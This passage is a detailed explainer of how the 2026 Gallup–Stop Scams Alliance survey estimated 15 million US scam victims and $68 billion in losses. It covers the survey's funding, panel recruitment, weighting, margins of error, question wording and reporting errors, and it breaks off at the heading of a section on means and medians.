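# How the Gallup–Stop Scams Alliance survey estimated 15 million US scam victims and $68 billion in losses

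## The survey and the two ways of counting scams

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates how many US adults lost money to scams in 2025 and how much they lost. The nonprofit Stop Scams Alliance commissioned the report, and Gallup, a polling company, surveyed 5,173 adults for it in early 2026. The two organizations released the results on 30 June 2026. Six percent of adults said that a scammer had personally deceived them out of money during 2025. Scaled up to the whole adult population, the survey responses amount to about 15 million victims and $68 billion in losses. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), Gallup's article on the findings, puts the losses at $186 million a day. The $68 billion total is more than four times the roughly $16 billion in losses that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counted from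 complaints for 2025.

Gallup defined a scam as someone deceiving the victim into losing money, so a stolen card number does not qualify unless the thief tricked its owner. The survey asked about scams against anyone in the respondent's household. A personal victim is a respondent who said they were deceived themselves, while a household scam is any 2025 scam a respondent described, whether against them or someone living with them. Six percent of adults were personal victims, and another 4% described a scam against someone else in their home. Only personal victims count towards the 15 million and the $68 billion, because Gallup was projecting to a population of individuals and two adults in one home could otherwise each report the same scam.

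The numbers are easy to mix up. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026), published eight days after the release, reported that 68% of adults were personally scammed in 2025 and 24% at any point in their lives. Both figures can't be right, because anyone scammed in 2025 has also been scammed in their lifetime. The 68% most likely came from confusion with the $68 billion in estimated losses.

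### Who commissioned the survey and who paid

Ken Westbrook founded and runs Stop Scams Alliance. He spent 33 years in US intelligence, including some at the CIA, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ken Westbrook*. His group wants government and companies to block scams before they reach consumers. Stop Scams Alliance's *About Us* lists among its goals documenting the extent of consumer fraud and raising public awareness of the "crisis", so the group had an interest in a high estimate. Somos' *Gallup and Stop Scams Alliance to Explore the Scope and Impact* (2025), which announced the project in December 2025, described scams as significantly underreported a month before Gallup began collecting answers.

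Yet the survey's estimates were well below those on the Stop Scams Alliance home page, which had cited 21 million victims a year, from an October 2023 Gallup poll, and $158 billion in annual losses, from an FTC estimate that adjusts for unreported fraud. If the sponsor could have pushed the loss total up, it would probably not have accepted less than half the figure on its own website. This is decent evidence that nobody inflated the new total to suit the sponsor, though it doesn't show that the total is right.

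Twelve organisations funded the survey, and the report names them without giving amounts. Four are from finance: JPMorganChase, Navy Federal Credit Union, the American Bankers Association Foundation and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the charitable arm of the body that oversees US brokerage firms. Two are telecommunications companies, AT&T and Somos, and two, Feedzai and Netcraft, sell protection against fraud. The others are Meta, Match Group, which owns dating apps, Checkr.org and an industry working group against messaging abuse. Some of these organisations already knew Westbrook. Aspen Institute's *United We Stand*, a national strategy against scams, lists him alongside staff of Meta, Match Group and J.P. Morgan Chase.

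Pape (2026), in *Banks See $68 Billion In Scam Losses Washington Misses*, wrote that the findings add to a dispute in Washington over whether banks must cover more of their customers' losses. Pape (2026), in *GOP fraud plan*, reported that in July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined to make banks bear losses from authorised scams, in which the customer makes the payment. The question was still open at the end of November, when Singleton (2026), in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, argued against such liability for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A large total could hurt banks in that dispute but help them argue for the SCAM Act, a bill that would make online platforms verify who their advertisers are. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, state associations* (2026) describes a joint letter in which the American Bankers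 Association and 52 state associations backed the bill.

Meta, a co-funder, runs the kind of platform the bill is aimed at. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025, in an article reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that Meta had internally projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower. In December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect its users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). Meta therefore has reason to care about the survey's findings on where scams begin, probably more than about the national total. AT&T has a similar reason to care about the share that begins with a phone call.

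Companies that sell fraud detection have a simpler interest, since their market grows with the problem. Feedzai's *What's Unifying Americans in Polarizing Times?* (2026), posted on the day of the release, advertises the company's scam-detection product among the survey's figures.

Gallup states that the report's insights are its own and do not necessarily represent the views of its partners and funders. The funders have differing interests in how large the total is, and Gallup printed the formula, the inputs and the wording of the main questions, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. The choice of what to ask is harder to check. Gallup asked whether the government does enough to keep scammers away from people, and 82% of adults said it does too little. The report has no comparable result for banks, phone companies or social media platforms. There may be an innocent reason for that, but if the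 funding influenced the report, it more likely affected the choice of topics than the $68 billion estimate.

### Adding up complaints or asking a sample

The FTC and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) measure scams by adding up the complaints they receive. These totals involve no sampling, so they have no margin of error. They also draw on many reports, and Pape noted that consumers filed 3 million fraud reports with the FTC in 2025. But this method misses victims who do not complain. According to Gallup's respondents, only 13% of household scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Complaint totals can also rise because more victims report, even if the number of scams stays the same.

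Complaints alone don't show how much goes unreported, so estimates of the total involve a lot of guesswork. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, put reported losses at a record $15.9 billion and mentioned estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

A pollster instead asks a random sample of the population, including people who never told anyone they were scammed. Only 472 of Gallup's respondents had a household scam to describe, compared with 3 million complaints, but results from a properly drawn sample can be generalized to the whole country. If 6% of the sample are personal victims, then about 6% of all adults are, provided that people answer correctly.

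That last condition is hard to meet. In January and February 2026, Gallup asked people about all of 2025. A respondent could easily forget losing $40 the previous spring, or misremember a scam from late 2024 as happening in 2025. Some victims are too ashamed to tell a pollster, even though Gallup promised confidentiality, and others never learn that they were scammed.

People also differ in what they call a scam. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026), an Associated Press story on some of the survey's findings, quotes a woman who ordered goods that never came. She thought the seller was a legitimate company until she read the reviews. Another customer might have blamed the same loss on a bad shop and told the survey they had not been scammed.

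Only about one adult in seventeen was a personal victim, so if even a small fraction of the others wrongly answer yes, the estimate rises noticeably. Victims who answer no because they have forgotten or are ashamed lower the estimate, but the two kinds of error do not cancel out neatly.

Finally, the estimates depend partly on chance, because a different 5,173 adults would have given somewhat different answers. Statisticians can at least estimate the size of this error.

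### Mean, median, weight and confidence interval

Suppose that a pollster finds ten victims. Nine lost $500 each and one lost $50,000, which makes $54,500 in all.

The mean is the total divided by the number of victims, or $5,450 in this example. The median is the middle value when the losses are sorted by size, or $500. The median fairly describes what a typical victim lost, and nobody in the example lost anything close to the mean. But only the mean can be used to calculate the total. Multiplying it by the ten victims gives $54,500, while multiplying the median by ten gives $5,000, which leaves out more than nine-tenths of the money.

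Gallup's real figures follow much the same pattern. The median loss in a household scam was $500 and the mean was $5,578. Gallup based the $68 billion estimate on the mean for personal victims alone, which was lower, at $4,371. Feedzai reported the $68 billion alongside the household mean, and dividing the total by that mean gives about 12 million victims instead of 15 million.

A weight is a number that makes a respondent count for more or less, so that the sample matches the population. Suppose the person who lost $50,000 belongs to a group whose share of the population is twice its share of the sample. The pollster gives that person a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1. The ten victims now count as eleven, their losses come to $104,500, and the mean rises from $5,450 to $9,500. The median stays at $500. Gallup weighted its sample to match the country on gender, age, race, Hispanic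 ethnicity and education. This is a sound correction, but it can give one unusual respondent a large effect on the mean.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. One way to build it, which Gallup used for its mean losses, is called the bootstrap. The pollster draws ten answers at random from the ten already collected, putting each back before drawing the next, and works out the mean. A computer repeats this thousands of times. With the unweighted example, the draws come out like this:

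| Times the $50,000 loss turns up | Mean of the ten answers | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 35% |
| 1 | $5,450 | 39% |
| 2 | $10,400 | 19% |
| 3 | $15,350 | 6% |
| 4 or more | $20,300 or more | 1% |

The middle 95% of the draws range from $500 to $15,350. The range is so wide because the result depends almost entirely on how often one person appears.

Even so, the interval can mislead. If one victim in ten across the whole population lost $50,000 and the rest lost $500, about 35% of random samples of ten victims would include only $500 losses. For those samples, the bootstrap would return an interval from $500 to $500, far below the true mean of $5,450. A larger sample makes this kind of error much less likely, but it can still miss very rare, very large losses. Confidence intervals also measure only the uncertainty from random sampling, so they don't account for forgetting,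 shame or misunderstood questions.

### The calculation in one line

Gallup's estimate comes from a single multiplication:

**total loss = adult population × share scammed × mean loss**

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of victims, and multiplying that by the third, the mean loss, gives the total losses. If the ten invented victims came from a survey of 200 people in a town of 10,000 adults, the share scammed would be 5% and the town would have about 500 victims. At a mean loss of $5,450, they would have lost about $2.7 million. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of the mean gives a range of $250,000 to nearly $7.7 million, without allowing for any error in the 5%. Gallup used about 267 million adults, a share of 5.8% and a mean loss of $4,371. An error in any of these changes the $68 billion estimate by the same percentage.

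## Who was asked, and what they were asked

Everyone who answered the survey belongs to the Gallup Panel, which Gallup started in 2004. The panel has about 100,000 US adults, who agree to take Gallup's surveys, usually two or three a month, in return for small rewards such as gift cards.

### Recruiting the panel

Gallup recruits members mainly by calling landline and mobile numbers at random and inviting people who answer. It also writes to randomly chosen addresses. According to a Gallup question-and-answer sheet (2022), phone recruitment runs every month. The mailings go out three or four times a year and typically target particular groups, such as households with an adult under 30. Anyone who joins by mail needs a single-use ID.

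Pollsters call this a probability-based panel because it recruits members at random. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up. Pew Research Center (2023) compared both kinds with 28 known benchmarks and found that the opt-in samples had twice the average error. Raynes, in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, reports that Gallup's panel members failed an average of 0.7 out of 20 checks for careless or automated answering, compared with 1.9 for opt-in respondents. Careful answers matter more in a survey of scam victims than in most surveys because few adults are victims.

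Gallup chooses at random whom to invite, but most people decline. The 2022 sheet gives a typical recruitment rate of about 10% and a typical survey response rate of about 40% among invited members. At those rates, about 4 in every 100 people originally approached would answer a given survey, before subtracting members who have since left. *Sustaining Engagement in a Probability-Based Panel* (Rivera and Schreiner, 2026) reports 2025 online response rates of 50% for members who had agreed to receive text messages, 46% for those who had refused and 23% for those with no recorded choice.

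NORC's *Response rate transparency in panels* argues that pollsters should calculate the response rate from every stage, not just the last. NORC runs a competing panel. Low cumulative rates are normal for panel surveys. In a May and June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 87% of the sampled panel members answered, but the cumulative response rate was 3%. Gallup published neither figure for the scam survey.

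According to Gallup's 2022 sheet, the members who leave the panel fastest include people under 30, people with no education beyond high school, and Black and Hispanic people. Rivera, Marlar and Schreiner (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of SMS Survey Invitation Methods*, found a similar pattern in who responds to surveys. In a 2024 survey on crime and politics, among members who had not agreed to text messages, 54% of White members responded, compared with 40% of Hispanic and 36% of Black members. For most projects, Gallup draws a stratified sample from the panel, which lets it invite more people from the groups that respond less.

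### Web and mail

Panel members who had given Gallup an email address took the scam survey online between 9 and 22 January 2026. The others took it by mail between 8 January and 18 February. Gallup says it can reach about 80,000 members by email, but the scam report doesn't break down the 5,173 responses by online and mail.

Without the paper version, the survey would probably overstate the number of victims, because people who are never online can't fall for a fake web shop. Of the household scams in the survey, 17% began with a purchase on a website. Some panels instead give their offline members internet access, but Gallup objected in its 2022 sheet that these people then stop representing the offline population.

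Neither the web nor the mail version involves an interviewer. Gallup has found that people can answer the same question differently on the phone than on paper or a screen, partly because someone is listening. A victim who feels foolish may find it easier to tick a box than to tell a stranger, so the survey probably picked up some scams that a phone poll would have missed.

### Weighting and the margin of error

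Gallup took its weighting targets for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Weighting affects the scam estimate because victim rates differ between groups. Malek Ash reports that 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree were personal victims, compared with 4% of graduates. If graduates made up half of the sample but only a third of the population, the unweighted share of victims would be 5.5% and the weighted share 6%, a difference of about 1.3 million people. The rates were also higher among Black adults (8%) and Hispanic adults (9%) than among White adults (5%). Since several of the groups with more victims also drop out of the panel more often, an unweighted estimate would probably be too low.

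Weighting reduces precision because some respondents count more than others. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the sampling variance. A common approximation divides the average of the squared weights by the square of the average weight. Gallup reports a design effect of 1.4 for the scam survey, which is what this formula would give if half the sample had a weight of 0.37 and the other half 1.63. The survey's 5,173 respondents therefore give about as much precision as 3,700 would in a sample that needed no weighting.

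The published margin of error follows from this. For a simple random sample, the variance of a percentage is p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where the variance is largest and p × (1 − p) is 0.25. Multiplying by the design effect, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96, the standard factor for 95% confidence, gives:

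**1.96 × √(1.4 × 0.25 / 5,173) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points**

Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for the same survey. The formula gives 1.4 without the design effect, so it was very likely left out. For the 472 respondents who reported a household scam, Gallup gives a margin of 5.2 points. A design effect of 1.4 would make that 5.3, so Gallup seems to have calculated a slightly lower design effect, about 1.3, for this smaller group.

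None of these margins applies to the estimate that 6% of adults were personal victims. The margin shrinks as an answer gets rarer. Another Gallup Panel survey, described in *Are individuals who are positive about artificial intelligence also more unsure?*, had a margin of 2.1 points for answers near 50% and 1.3 points for answers near 10%. That survey had a wider margin than the scam survey despite having more respondents (5,835), which implies a design effect of about 2.7. The scam survey's weights were therefore much milder. Either its sample was closer to the population before weighting, or Gallup adjusted it for fewer traits.

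### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that a 30-year-old Hispanic woman without a degree who takes part can represent women of the same description who hung up on the recruiter. If those women lose money to scammers more or less often than the women who take part, matching the sample on age, ethnicity and education won't reveal the difference.

Gallup's weighting targets did not include income, although lower-income households had more victims and education captures only part of that difference. They also left out region, which Gallup usually includes when it weights panel samples. The 2023 phone poll behind the earlier figure of 21 million victims used a longer list that included region, population density and type of phone (Gallup 2023).

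Other differences concern habits and character, which government population figures barely cover. Pew Research Center (2016) tested nine online samples and found that all of them had too many people who were active in politics and their communities, with a very large excess of volunteers. For a later test of six panels, Pew weighted on 12 variables, including volunteering, voter registration and how often people went online. The weighting Gallup describes for the scam survey includes nothing comparable.

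The way people join the panel could matter even more for this topic, because most members once answered a call from an unknown number and agreed to a stranger's request. In the survey, 15% of household scams began with a phone call. If people who hang up on unknown callers are less often victims, the panel has too many victims and the estimate is too high.

The survey could also have undercounted victims. Malek Ash notes that a scam can leave its victims more guarded, and someone who has just lost money to a fake text message may well ignore a text from Gallup. A person with dementia is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and a healthy person of the same age is a poor substitute if scammers target people who are confused. It's hard to say which of these effects is larger. Each percentage point of difference between the share of victims in the weighted sample and in the population would change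 the estimate by about 2.7 million people, and the margin of error doesn't cover this kind of error.

### The definition and the six questions

Before asking about scams, the questionnaire defined a scam as "when someone is deceived into losing money". It excluded identity theft, fraudulent credit card charges and card skimming (copying a card with a hidden device), unless someone had personally tricked the respondent.

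Gallup printed six questions, with a warning that they are excerpts and not in the exact order or layout of the full survey:

| Question | What Gallup asked | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Has a scammer ever deceived a family member outside your household into losing money, at any time in your adult life? | Yes, no, don't know |
| Q2 | Has this happened to someone living with you? | Yes, no, don't know |
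| Q3 | Has it happened to you? | Yes (with the number of times), no, don't know |
| Q4 | In 2025, did a scammer deceive you or someone in your household into losing money or giving access to a financial account? | Yes, no, don't know |
| Q5 | Who was deceived? | Myself, another person in my household |
| Q6 | How much money was lost in total, including any that the victim later got back? | A dollar amount |

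M3AAWG, the working group on messaging abuse that helped pay for the survey, writes in *With Scams in America Spiraling, Research Confirms the Urgent Need* that many of its members designed the survey's questions. That is more involvement than Gallup's list of funders suggests. Still, the questions behind the national totals don't look biased towards a high number, since the definition excludes ordinary card fraud and people could describe only one scam. The key phrase in Q4 also comes from an earlier Gallup poll, which asked in 2023 whether anyone in the household was "tricked by a scammer into sending money or providing access to a financial account".

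Q1 to Q3 supply the survey's lifetime figures, such as the 44% of adults with a family member outside their household who has lost money to a scam, and are not used in the national totals. If they came before Q4 in the actual survey, they may also have helped respondents separate an old scam from one in 2025. In Q3, respondents were asked how many scams they had experienced over their lifetime, but none of the printed questions covers the number in 2025. With that number, it would have been possible to estimate how many scams the survey left out.

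Q4 covers more than the definition above it. Someone who gave a caller their bank password can answer yes even if the bank blocked the transfer. Gallup therefore excluded anyone who reported a scam but then said that no money was lost. This lowers the victim count but doesn't change the dollar total. If Gallup had kept one such person for every ten victims, the count would have risen by a tenth and the mean loss would have fallen from $4,371 to $3,974, so the total would still be $68 billion.

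Respondents reported the original loss in Q6, so the $68 billion includes money that banks or payment companies later returned. Victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of the household scams and at least part of the money in the other third, so their final losses must be less than $68 billion.

The printed questions also don't separate a family's money from a business's. One woman told Gallup about her father, who was running a payroll when a scammer posing as an employee had the pay sent to a different account. Claims Journal describes a couple with a small business who lost $15,000 in the same way. If an owner like that took the survey, they could report the company's loss as their own.

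### Only the most costly scam

Between Q4 and Q5, Gallup told people whose household had experienced several scams in 2025 to think only of the most costly one. All their later answers refer to that scam.

A person who fell for two scams counts as one victim, and the smaller loss is left out of the dollar total. If two people in the same home each fell for a different scam, the one who lost less has to answer "Another person in my household" and isn't counted in the 15 million. Malek Ash describes the 4% who gave this answer as people who "themselves were not scammed", but some of them may have been.

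The rule probably hides few victims. If all adults lived in pairs and scams struck the two partners independently, a victim's partner would also be a victim about 6% of the time, and would have lost more in about half of those cases. The rule would then hide roughly 3% of victims, and the true share of adults who were victims would be 6.0% instead of 5.8%. People who live together are often exposed to the same scams, so the rule likely hides a larger share of victims than this. Leaving out these victims affects the dollar total even less, because the rule always omits the smaller of the two losses. The published results don't show how much money was lost to second scams against the same person.

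Children's losses are missing too. A scam against a teenager can count as a household scam, but the teenager isn't a respondent and can't be counted as a personal victim. A child's loss can also take the place of an adult's smaller loss.

Joint losses push the estimates up. Suppose both members of a couple write to a fake landlord and pay the deposit from a shared account. Q5 asks for the "primary individual" who dealt with the scammer, which should lead many couples to name the same person. But the only options are "Myself" and "Another person in my household", and each partner could sincerely choose the first. Both would then report the full deposit in Q6.

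The 2022 sheet says that Gallup may limit a survey to one adult per household, and that this is its more typical approach. Even with that limit, the projection counts a couple's lost deposit twice if either spouse would claim the whole amount. This is because each respondent represents about 52,000 adults on average, and Gallup will reach the husband in some couples and the wife in others.

There is a hint of this in the results. If every home had two adults who knew about each other's scams and agreed on who the victim was, the answers "Myself" and "Another person" would be equally common. Gallup found 6% for "Myself" and 4% for "Another person". People who live alone explain some of the gap, although homes with children or more than two adults should narrow it. The rest may come from couples who both answer "Myself", or from people who never told their partner about a scam. Scams kept from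 a partner don't affect the national totals, which don't use what people say about others in their home. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more.

### One household, three possible answers

An invented household consists of Ana, her husband Ben, her mother Rosa and a 15-year-old son. In 2025, Ana and Ben together paid $2,400 to a fake landlord. Ana also lost $300 to a fake online shop, Rosa lost $500 to a caller claiming to be from tech support, and the son lost $150 to someone selling items for a video game. A thief copied Ben's card and spent $700.

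The $700 falls outside the definition, because nobody tricked Ben. That leaves three adult victims, who lost $3,200 between them. Whichever adult Gallup happens to reach will answer yes to Q4 and then describe the fake landlord, the most costly scam:

| Person who answers | Q5 | Q6 | Counted in the national totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Myself | $2,400 | One victim, $2,400 |
| Ben | Myself | $2,400 | One victim, $2,400 |
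| Rosa | Another person in my household | $2,400 | Nothing |

Across many households like this one, Gallup would reach people in Ana's, Ben's and Rosa's positions about equally often. On average, the projection would give each household two victims, which is one too few, and $4,800 in losses, which is $1,600 too much. If Ben instead saw Ana as the main victim and answered "Another person in my household", the projection would give one victim and $2,400, both too low.

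Gallup calls its total "at least $68 billion," citing the scams its questions leave out, including second scams and those against children. Joint losses, which Gallup doesn't mention, could offset some or all of that undercount, so the questionnaire's rules alone don't make $68 billion a minimum.

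## From 5.8% of respondents to 15 million victims

Gallup's 5.8% share and the Current Population Survey's figure of 267,241,508 adults give the number of victims:

**0.058 × 267,241,508 = 15.5 million**

The report's text gives 15.1 million instead. Rounding can't explain this, because any share that rounds to 5.8% gives between 15.4 and 15.6 million. Getting 15.1 million requires either a share of 5.65% or a population of about 260 million. Gallup may have used an older population figure or a slightly different count of victims, but the report doesn't explain the difference. The $68 billion total matches 15.5 million victims, since 15.1 million at the same mean loss would give $66 billion.

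The gap of 0.4 million people corresponds to about eight of the 5,173 respondents. A different random sample could easily have changed the count by more than that.

### The sampling error

Gallup gives a confidence interval for the mean loss and for the dollar total, but not for the number of victims. The published inputs are enough to calculate one. With a share of 5.8% instead of 50%, and the design effect of 1.4, the margin of error is:

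**1.96 × √(1.4 × 0.058 × 0.942 / 5,173) = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points**

The share of victims could then be from 5.05% to 6.55%, or roughly 13.5 to 17.5 million people. The unexplained 0.4 million is a fifth of the 2 million margin on either side.

The true interval is probably a little wider. The design effect describes the whole sample and is most accurate for answers unrelated to the weights. The 472 respondents who reported a household scam make up 9.1% of the sample but 10% after weighting, so their average weight is higher than that of other respondents. If the design effect for personal victims were 2, the interval would run from 13.1 to 17.9 million.

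### Non-victims who answer yes

Gallup estimates that about 252 million adults were not personal victims of a scam in 2025. If 1% of them wrongly said they were, the count would rise by 2.5 million, while the same error rate among real victims would lower it by only 155,000. About one in six real victims would have to wrongly say no to offset the added 2.5 million.

Such mistakes can be common. DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy (2017), in *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud*, tested a questionnaire on 2,000 adults from an opt-in online panel in spring 2016. They left out the words "fraud", "scam" and "victim" because earlier research suggested that a survey about crime discourages some people from reporting fraud. Participants instead read descriptions of seven kinds of bad experience, such as paying for a product that turned out worthless. Half (50.3%) reported at least one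 from the past year.

When participants described these experiences in their own words, many cases involving products and services turned out not to be fraud. The researchers suspected people had been thinking of poor customer service, billing errors and misleading advertising. Only 19.8% of the sample had lost money and believed someone had deceived them on purpose.

Gallup's error rate is probably much lower than this. Its questionnaire defined a scam and asked about a "scammer", and its panel members tend to answer more carefully than people in opt-in panels. In the 2016 test, 14.6% of participants reported four or more kinds of fraud in one year, which suggests that some were ticking boxes without reading. But scams in Gallup's data most often start with an online purchase, which is also where people find it hardest to tell a scam from a bad purchase.

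DeLiema and colleagues recommended that a later government survey ask about disappointing purchases and investments before asking about fraud, so that people could report a loss that wasn't a scam without calling it fraud. Gallup's published questions don't include this step, and Gallup did not independently verify what victims told it.

The way researchers introduce a survey also affects how many people report fraud. *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) describes an experiment in which 3,000 adults randomly received one of three online questionnaires with identical fraud questions. One was introduced as a crime survey and began with questions about robbery, assault and break-ins. In that group, 24% reported fraud in the past year, compared with 27% for a version about consumer purchases and 28% for a neutral version about fraud.

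Gallup told respondents that it wanted to find out how often people are scammed, which is closest to the experiment's neutral version. If Gallup had presented its survey as a crime survey and its count had fallen by the same proportion as in the experiment, the estimate would be about 13.3 million victims. Beals cautions that the experiment can't show which version gives the more accurate rate. People who had just answered questions about robbery may have left out real cases of fraud, or only minor complaints that weren't really fraud.

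### Older scams that move into 2025

Forward telescoping is when people misdate an older event into the period a survey asks about. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Surveys* (1987) describes tests in Washington, San Jose and Baltimore in 1970 and 1971 that were partly meant to measure it. In these tests, called reverse record checks, researchers took crimes from official records and interviewed the victims to see what they reported.

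More recent numbers come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which the Census Bureau interviews households seven times at six-month intervals. From the second interview on, the previous interview serves as a boundary because interviewers know what the household reported then. The first interview has no boundary, and neither did Gallup's survey.

People report fewer crimes when an earlier interview marks the start of the period they are asked about. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2006* gives adjustment factors, based on 2005 data, for going from a first to a second interview: 0.81 for crimes against persons and 0.78 for crimes against households. Multiplying Gallup's estimate of 15.5 million victims by 0.81 gives 12.6 million.

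That correction is too large, because telescoping is only one reason for the drop. People also learn that a yes leads to many more questions, and some stop mentioning crimes. In 2003, the reported rate of violent crime fell from about 31 per 1,000 people in first interviews to 19 in sixth, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics attributes to this fatigue among respondents.

Berzofsky, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Survey Error Due to a Panel Design*, tried to separate telescoping from fatigue with data from 2007 to 2013. They assumed that the true crime rate lies between the rates from the first and second interviews. Telescoping inflates the rate from a first interview but fatigue doesn't affect it, and the same is true of a one-time survey. Their adjustment for fatigue was larger than their adjustment for telescoping, and they concluded that the official figures probably understate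 crime. If their assumption also holds for scams, correcting for telescoping alone would put the true number of victims between 12.6 and 15.5 million.

It's uncertain how well this carries over to Gallup. The crime survey asks about the past six months, while Gallup asked about a full year. Over a longer period, incidents wrongly remembered as happening after the starting date make up a smaller share of the total, but people also have to remember further back, though New Year's Day is an easy date to remember. Moore (2014) notes that people are likely to telescope serious crimes more than minor ones, so expensive scams from 2024 may be more likely than cheap ones to end up in the 2025 data. Telescoping could therefore inflate the dollar total by more than the victim count.

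Gallup's lifetime figures also suggest that people have trouble remembering or dating scams. Only 24% of adults said they had ever been personal victims. If scams hit a random 5.8% of adults every year, it would take less than five years to reach 24%. A sudden rise in scams doesn't convincingly explain the gap, because Gallup's 2023 poll found even more victims per year. Repeat victims explain part of it, since 10% of adults reported being scammed more than once. The rest is probably due to people forgetting old scams, which doesn't affect the 2025 estimate, and dating them too recently, which raises it.

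### Victims who answer no

To find out how many victims keep quiet, researchers can survey people they already know to be victims. The AARP Foundation, the charity of the US membership organisation for older people, commissioned such a study. According to AARP, interviewers spoke by telephone with 723 fraud victims and 1,509 people from the general population between May and August 2010. The victims' names came from law enforcement lists. Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011) reports that only 37% of the victims over 55 acknowledged being defrauded, compared with 56% of the younger ones. Beals cites studies in which up to 70% of known victims of certain types of fraud did not identify themselves as victims.

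If only half of all victims told Gallup the truth, and nobody else wrongly said yes, the real number of victims would be 31 million. But victims on law enforcement lists may differ from other victims, as Schneider (1981) points out for record checks in general. The AARP study included victims of investment and lottery fraud, while half of the household scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less. It is presumably easier to report being cheated by a fake web shop on a screen than to tell an interviewer about losing a retirement fund.

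A later AARP study asked people about common scams without calling them scams. In late 2020, according to AARP, NORC interviewed 3,280 adults from its probability-based panel, and 1,085 of them had lost money to a scam. In spring 2022, AARP again surveyed 890 people who had reported spending money in such situations, and 81% said they had not lost money to a scam in the period in question. People aged 50 and over were less likely than younger people to disclose a loss. AARP's researchers suggested that those who didn't report a loss had forgotten, were embarrassed or never realised that the situation was a scam.

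Some of them may have been right to answer no. The scenarios included charity donations and products for pain relief and weight loss. Someone who gave money to a real charity, or bought a real but useless pill, could have matched the description without being a victim. The 81% therefore mixes victims who answered no in 2022 with non-victims who answered yes in 2020. It's good evidence that the count depends heavily on whether the question uses the word "scam", but weak evidence of how many victims Gallup missed.

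### Putting the errors together

All of these errors fit into one formula, since someone whose scam really happened in 2024 is simply a non-victim who answers yes:

**true share = (reported share − a) / (b − a)**

Here *a* is the share of non-victims who wrongly answer yes and *b* is the share of victims who correctly do so. With a reported share of 5.8%, the true number of victims would be:

| Non-victims who answer yes | All victims answer yes | Three-quarters do | Half do |
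|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.5 million | 20.7 million | 31.0 million |
| 1% | 13.0 million | 17.3 million | 26.2 million |
| 2% | 10.4 million | 13.9 million | 21.2 million |
| 3% | 7.7 million | 10.4 million | 15.9 million |

Moving one step in any direction changes the estimate by more than the sampling error. If telescoping were as strong as the factor of 0.81 implies, it alone would make *a* about 1.2%. Confusion between scams and bad purchases would raise *a* further.

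The studies of known victims suggest that *b* is well below 100%, so the true number is more likely above 15 million than below it. This conclusion is weak, because nobody has measured either rate for Gallup's questions. If *b* is 75% and just 1.5% of non-victims answer yes, the true number would fall back to 15.5 million.

Gallup says the real losses could be higher than its estimate, partly because people may have forgotten scams or not wanted to report them. It doesn't mention telescoping or false yes answers, which would make both the count and the losses too high.

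### Differences between groups

Victim rates were higher among adults without a degree, Black and Hispanic adults and lower-income households, but Malek Ash reports no difference by age.

The difference between Black (8%) and Hispanic (9%) adults is small enough to be sampling error. Gallup doesn't say how many Hispanic adults took part, but if 600 did, the margin of error on the 9% would be about 2.7 points. The published rates are also broken down by only one trait at a time. Education, income and ethnicity are related, so the rates can't show whether a degree protects people from scams or whether graduates are scammed less for other reasons, such as higher incomes.

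Other surveys' results match Gallup's more closely on race than on education. In the 2016 test by DeLiema and colleagues, victims were more often Black or Hispanic than non-victims, but the two groups had similar levels of education. AARP (2026) found that 45% of Black respondents, the highest share of any group, and 39% of Hispanic respondents had been fraud victims. DeLiema et al. (2018) analysed three waves of a survey of older Americans from 2008 to 2012 and found that better-educated people reported fraud more often, the opposite of Gallup's result. They found no predictor that was consistent across all three waves. Their respondents were older than Gallup's and answered more than a decade earlier, so the scams were probably different.

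Some of these gaps may reflect who admits to being a victim. In Beals's experiment, the crime version of the survey's introduction lowered the probability of reporting fraud by seven percentage points among respondents who were not Black, but raised it by seven points among Black respondents. With the neutral version, the two groups were nearly level, at 28% and 26%. Gallup's introduction was not about crime in general, so this effect is probably small in its results.

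Gallup found similar scam rates across age groups, but underreporting may also have hidden a difference. If older and younger victims told Gallup about their scams at the rates found in the AARP Foundation's study (37% and 56%), equal reported rates would mean the true rate was about 1.5 times as high among older adults.

Gallup calls demographics a poor predictor of who was a scam victim in 2025. Even among Hispanic adults, who had the highest of these rates, 91% did not report being scammed personally.

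## From an average loss of $4,371 to $68 billion

The personal victims in the survey lost $4,371 each on average. Multiplying this by the number of victims gives the national total:

**15.5 million × $4,371 = $67.8 billion**

Gallup rounds this to $68 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the mean loss. Sampling error could change the estimated number of victims by about 13% in either direction, but Gallup's interval for the mean loss runs from 53% below $4,371 to 77% above it.

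### Two means and a median

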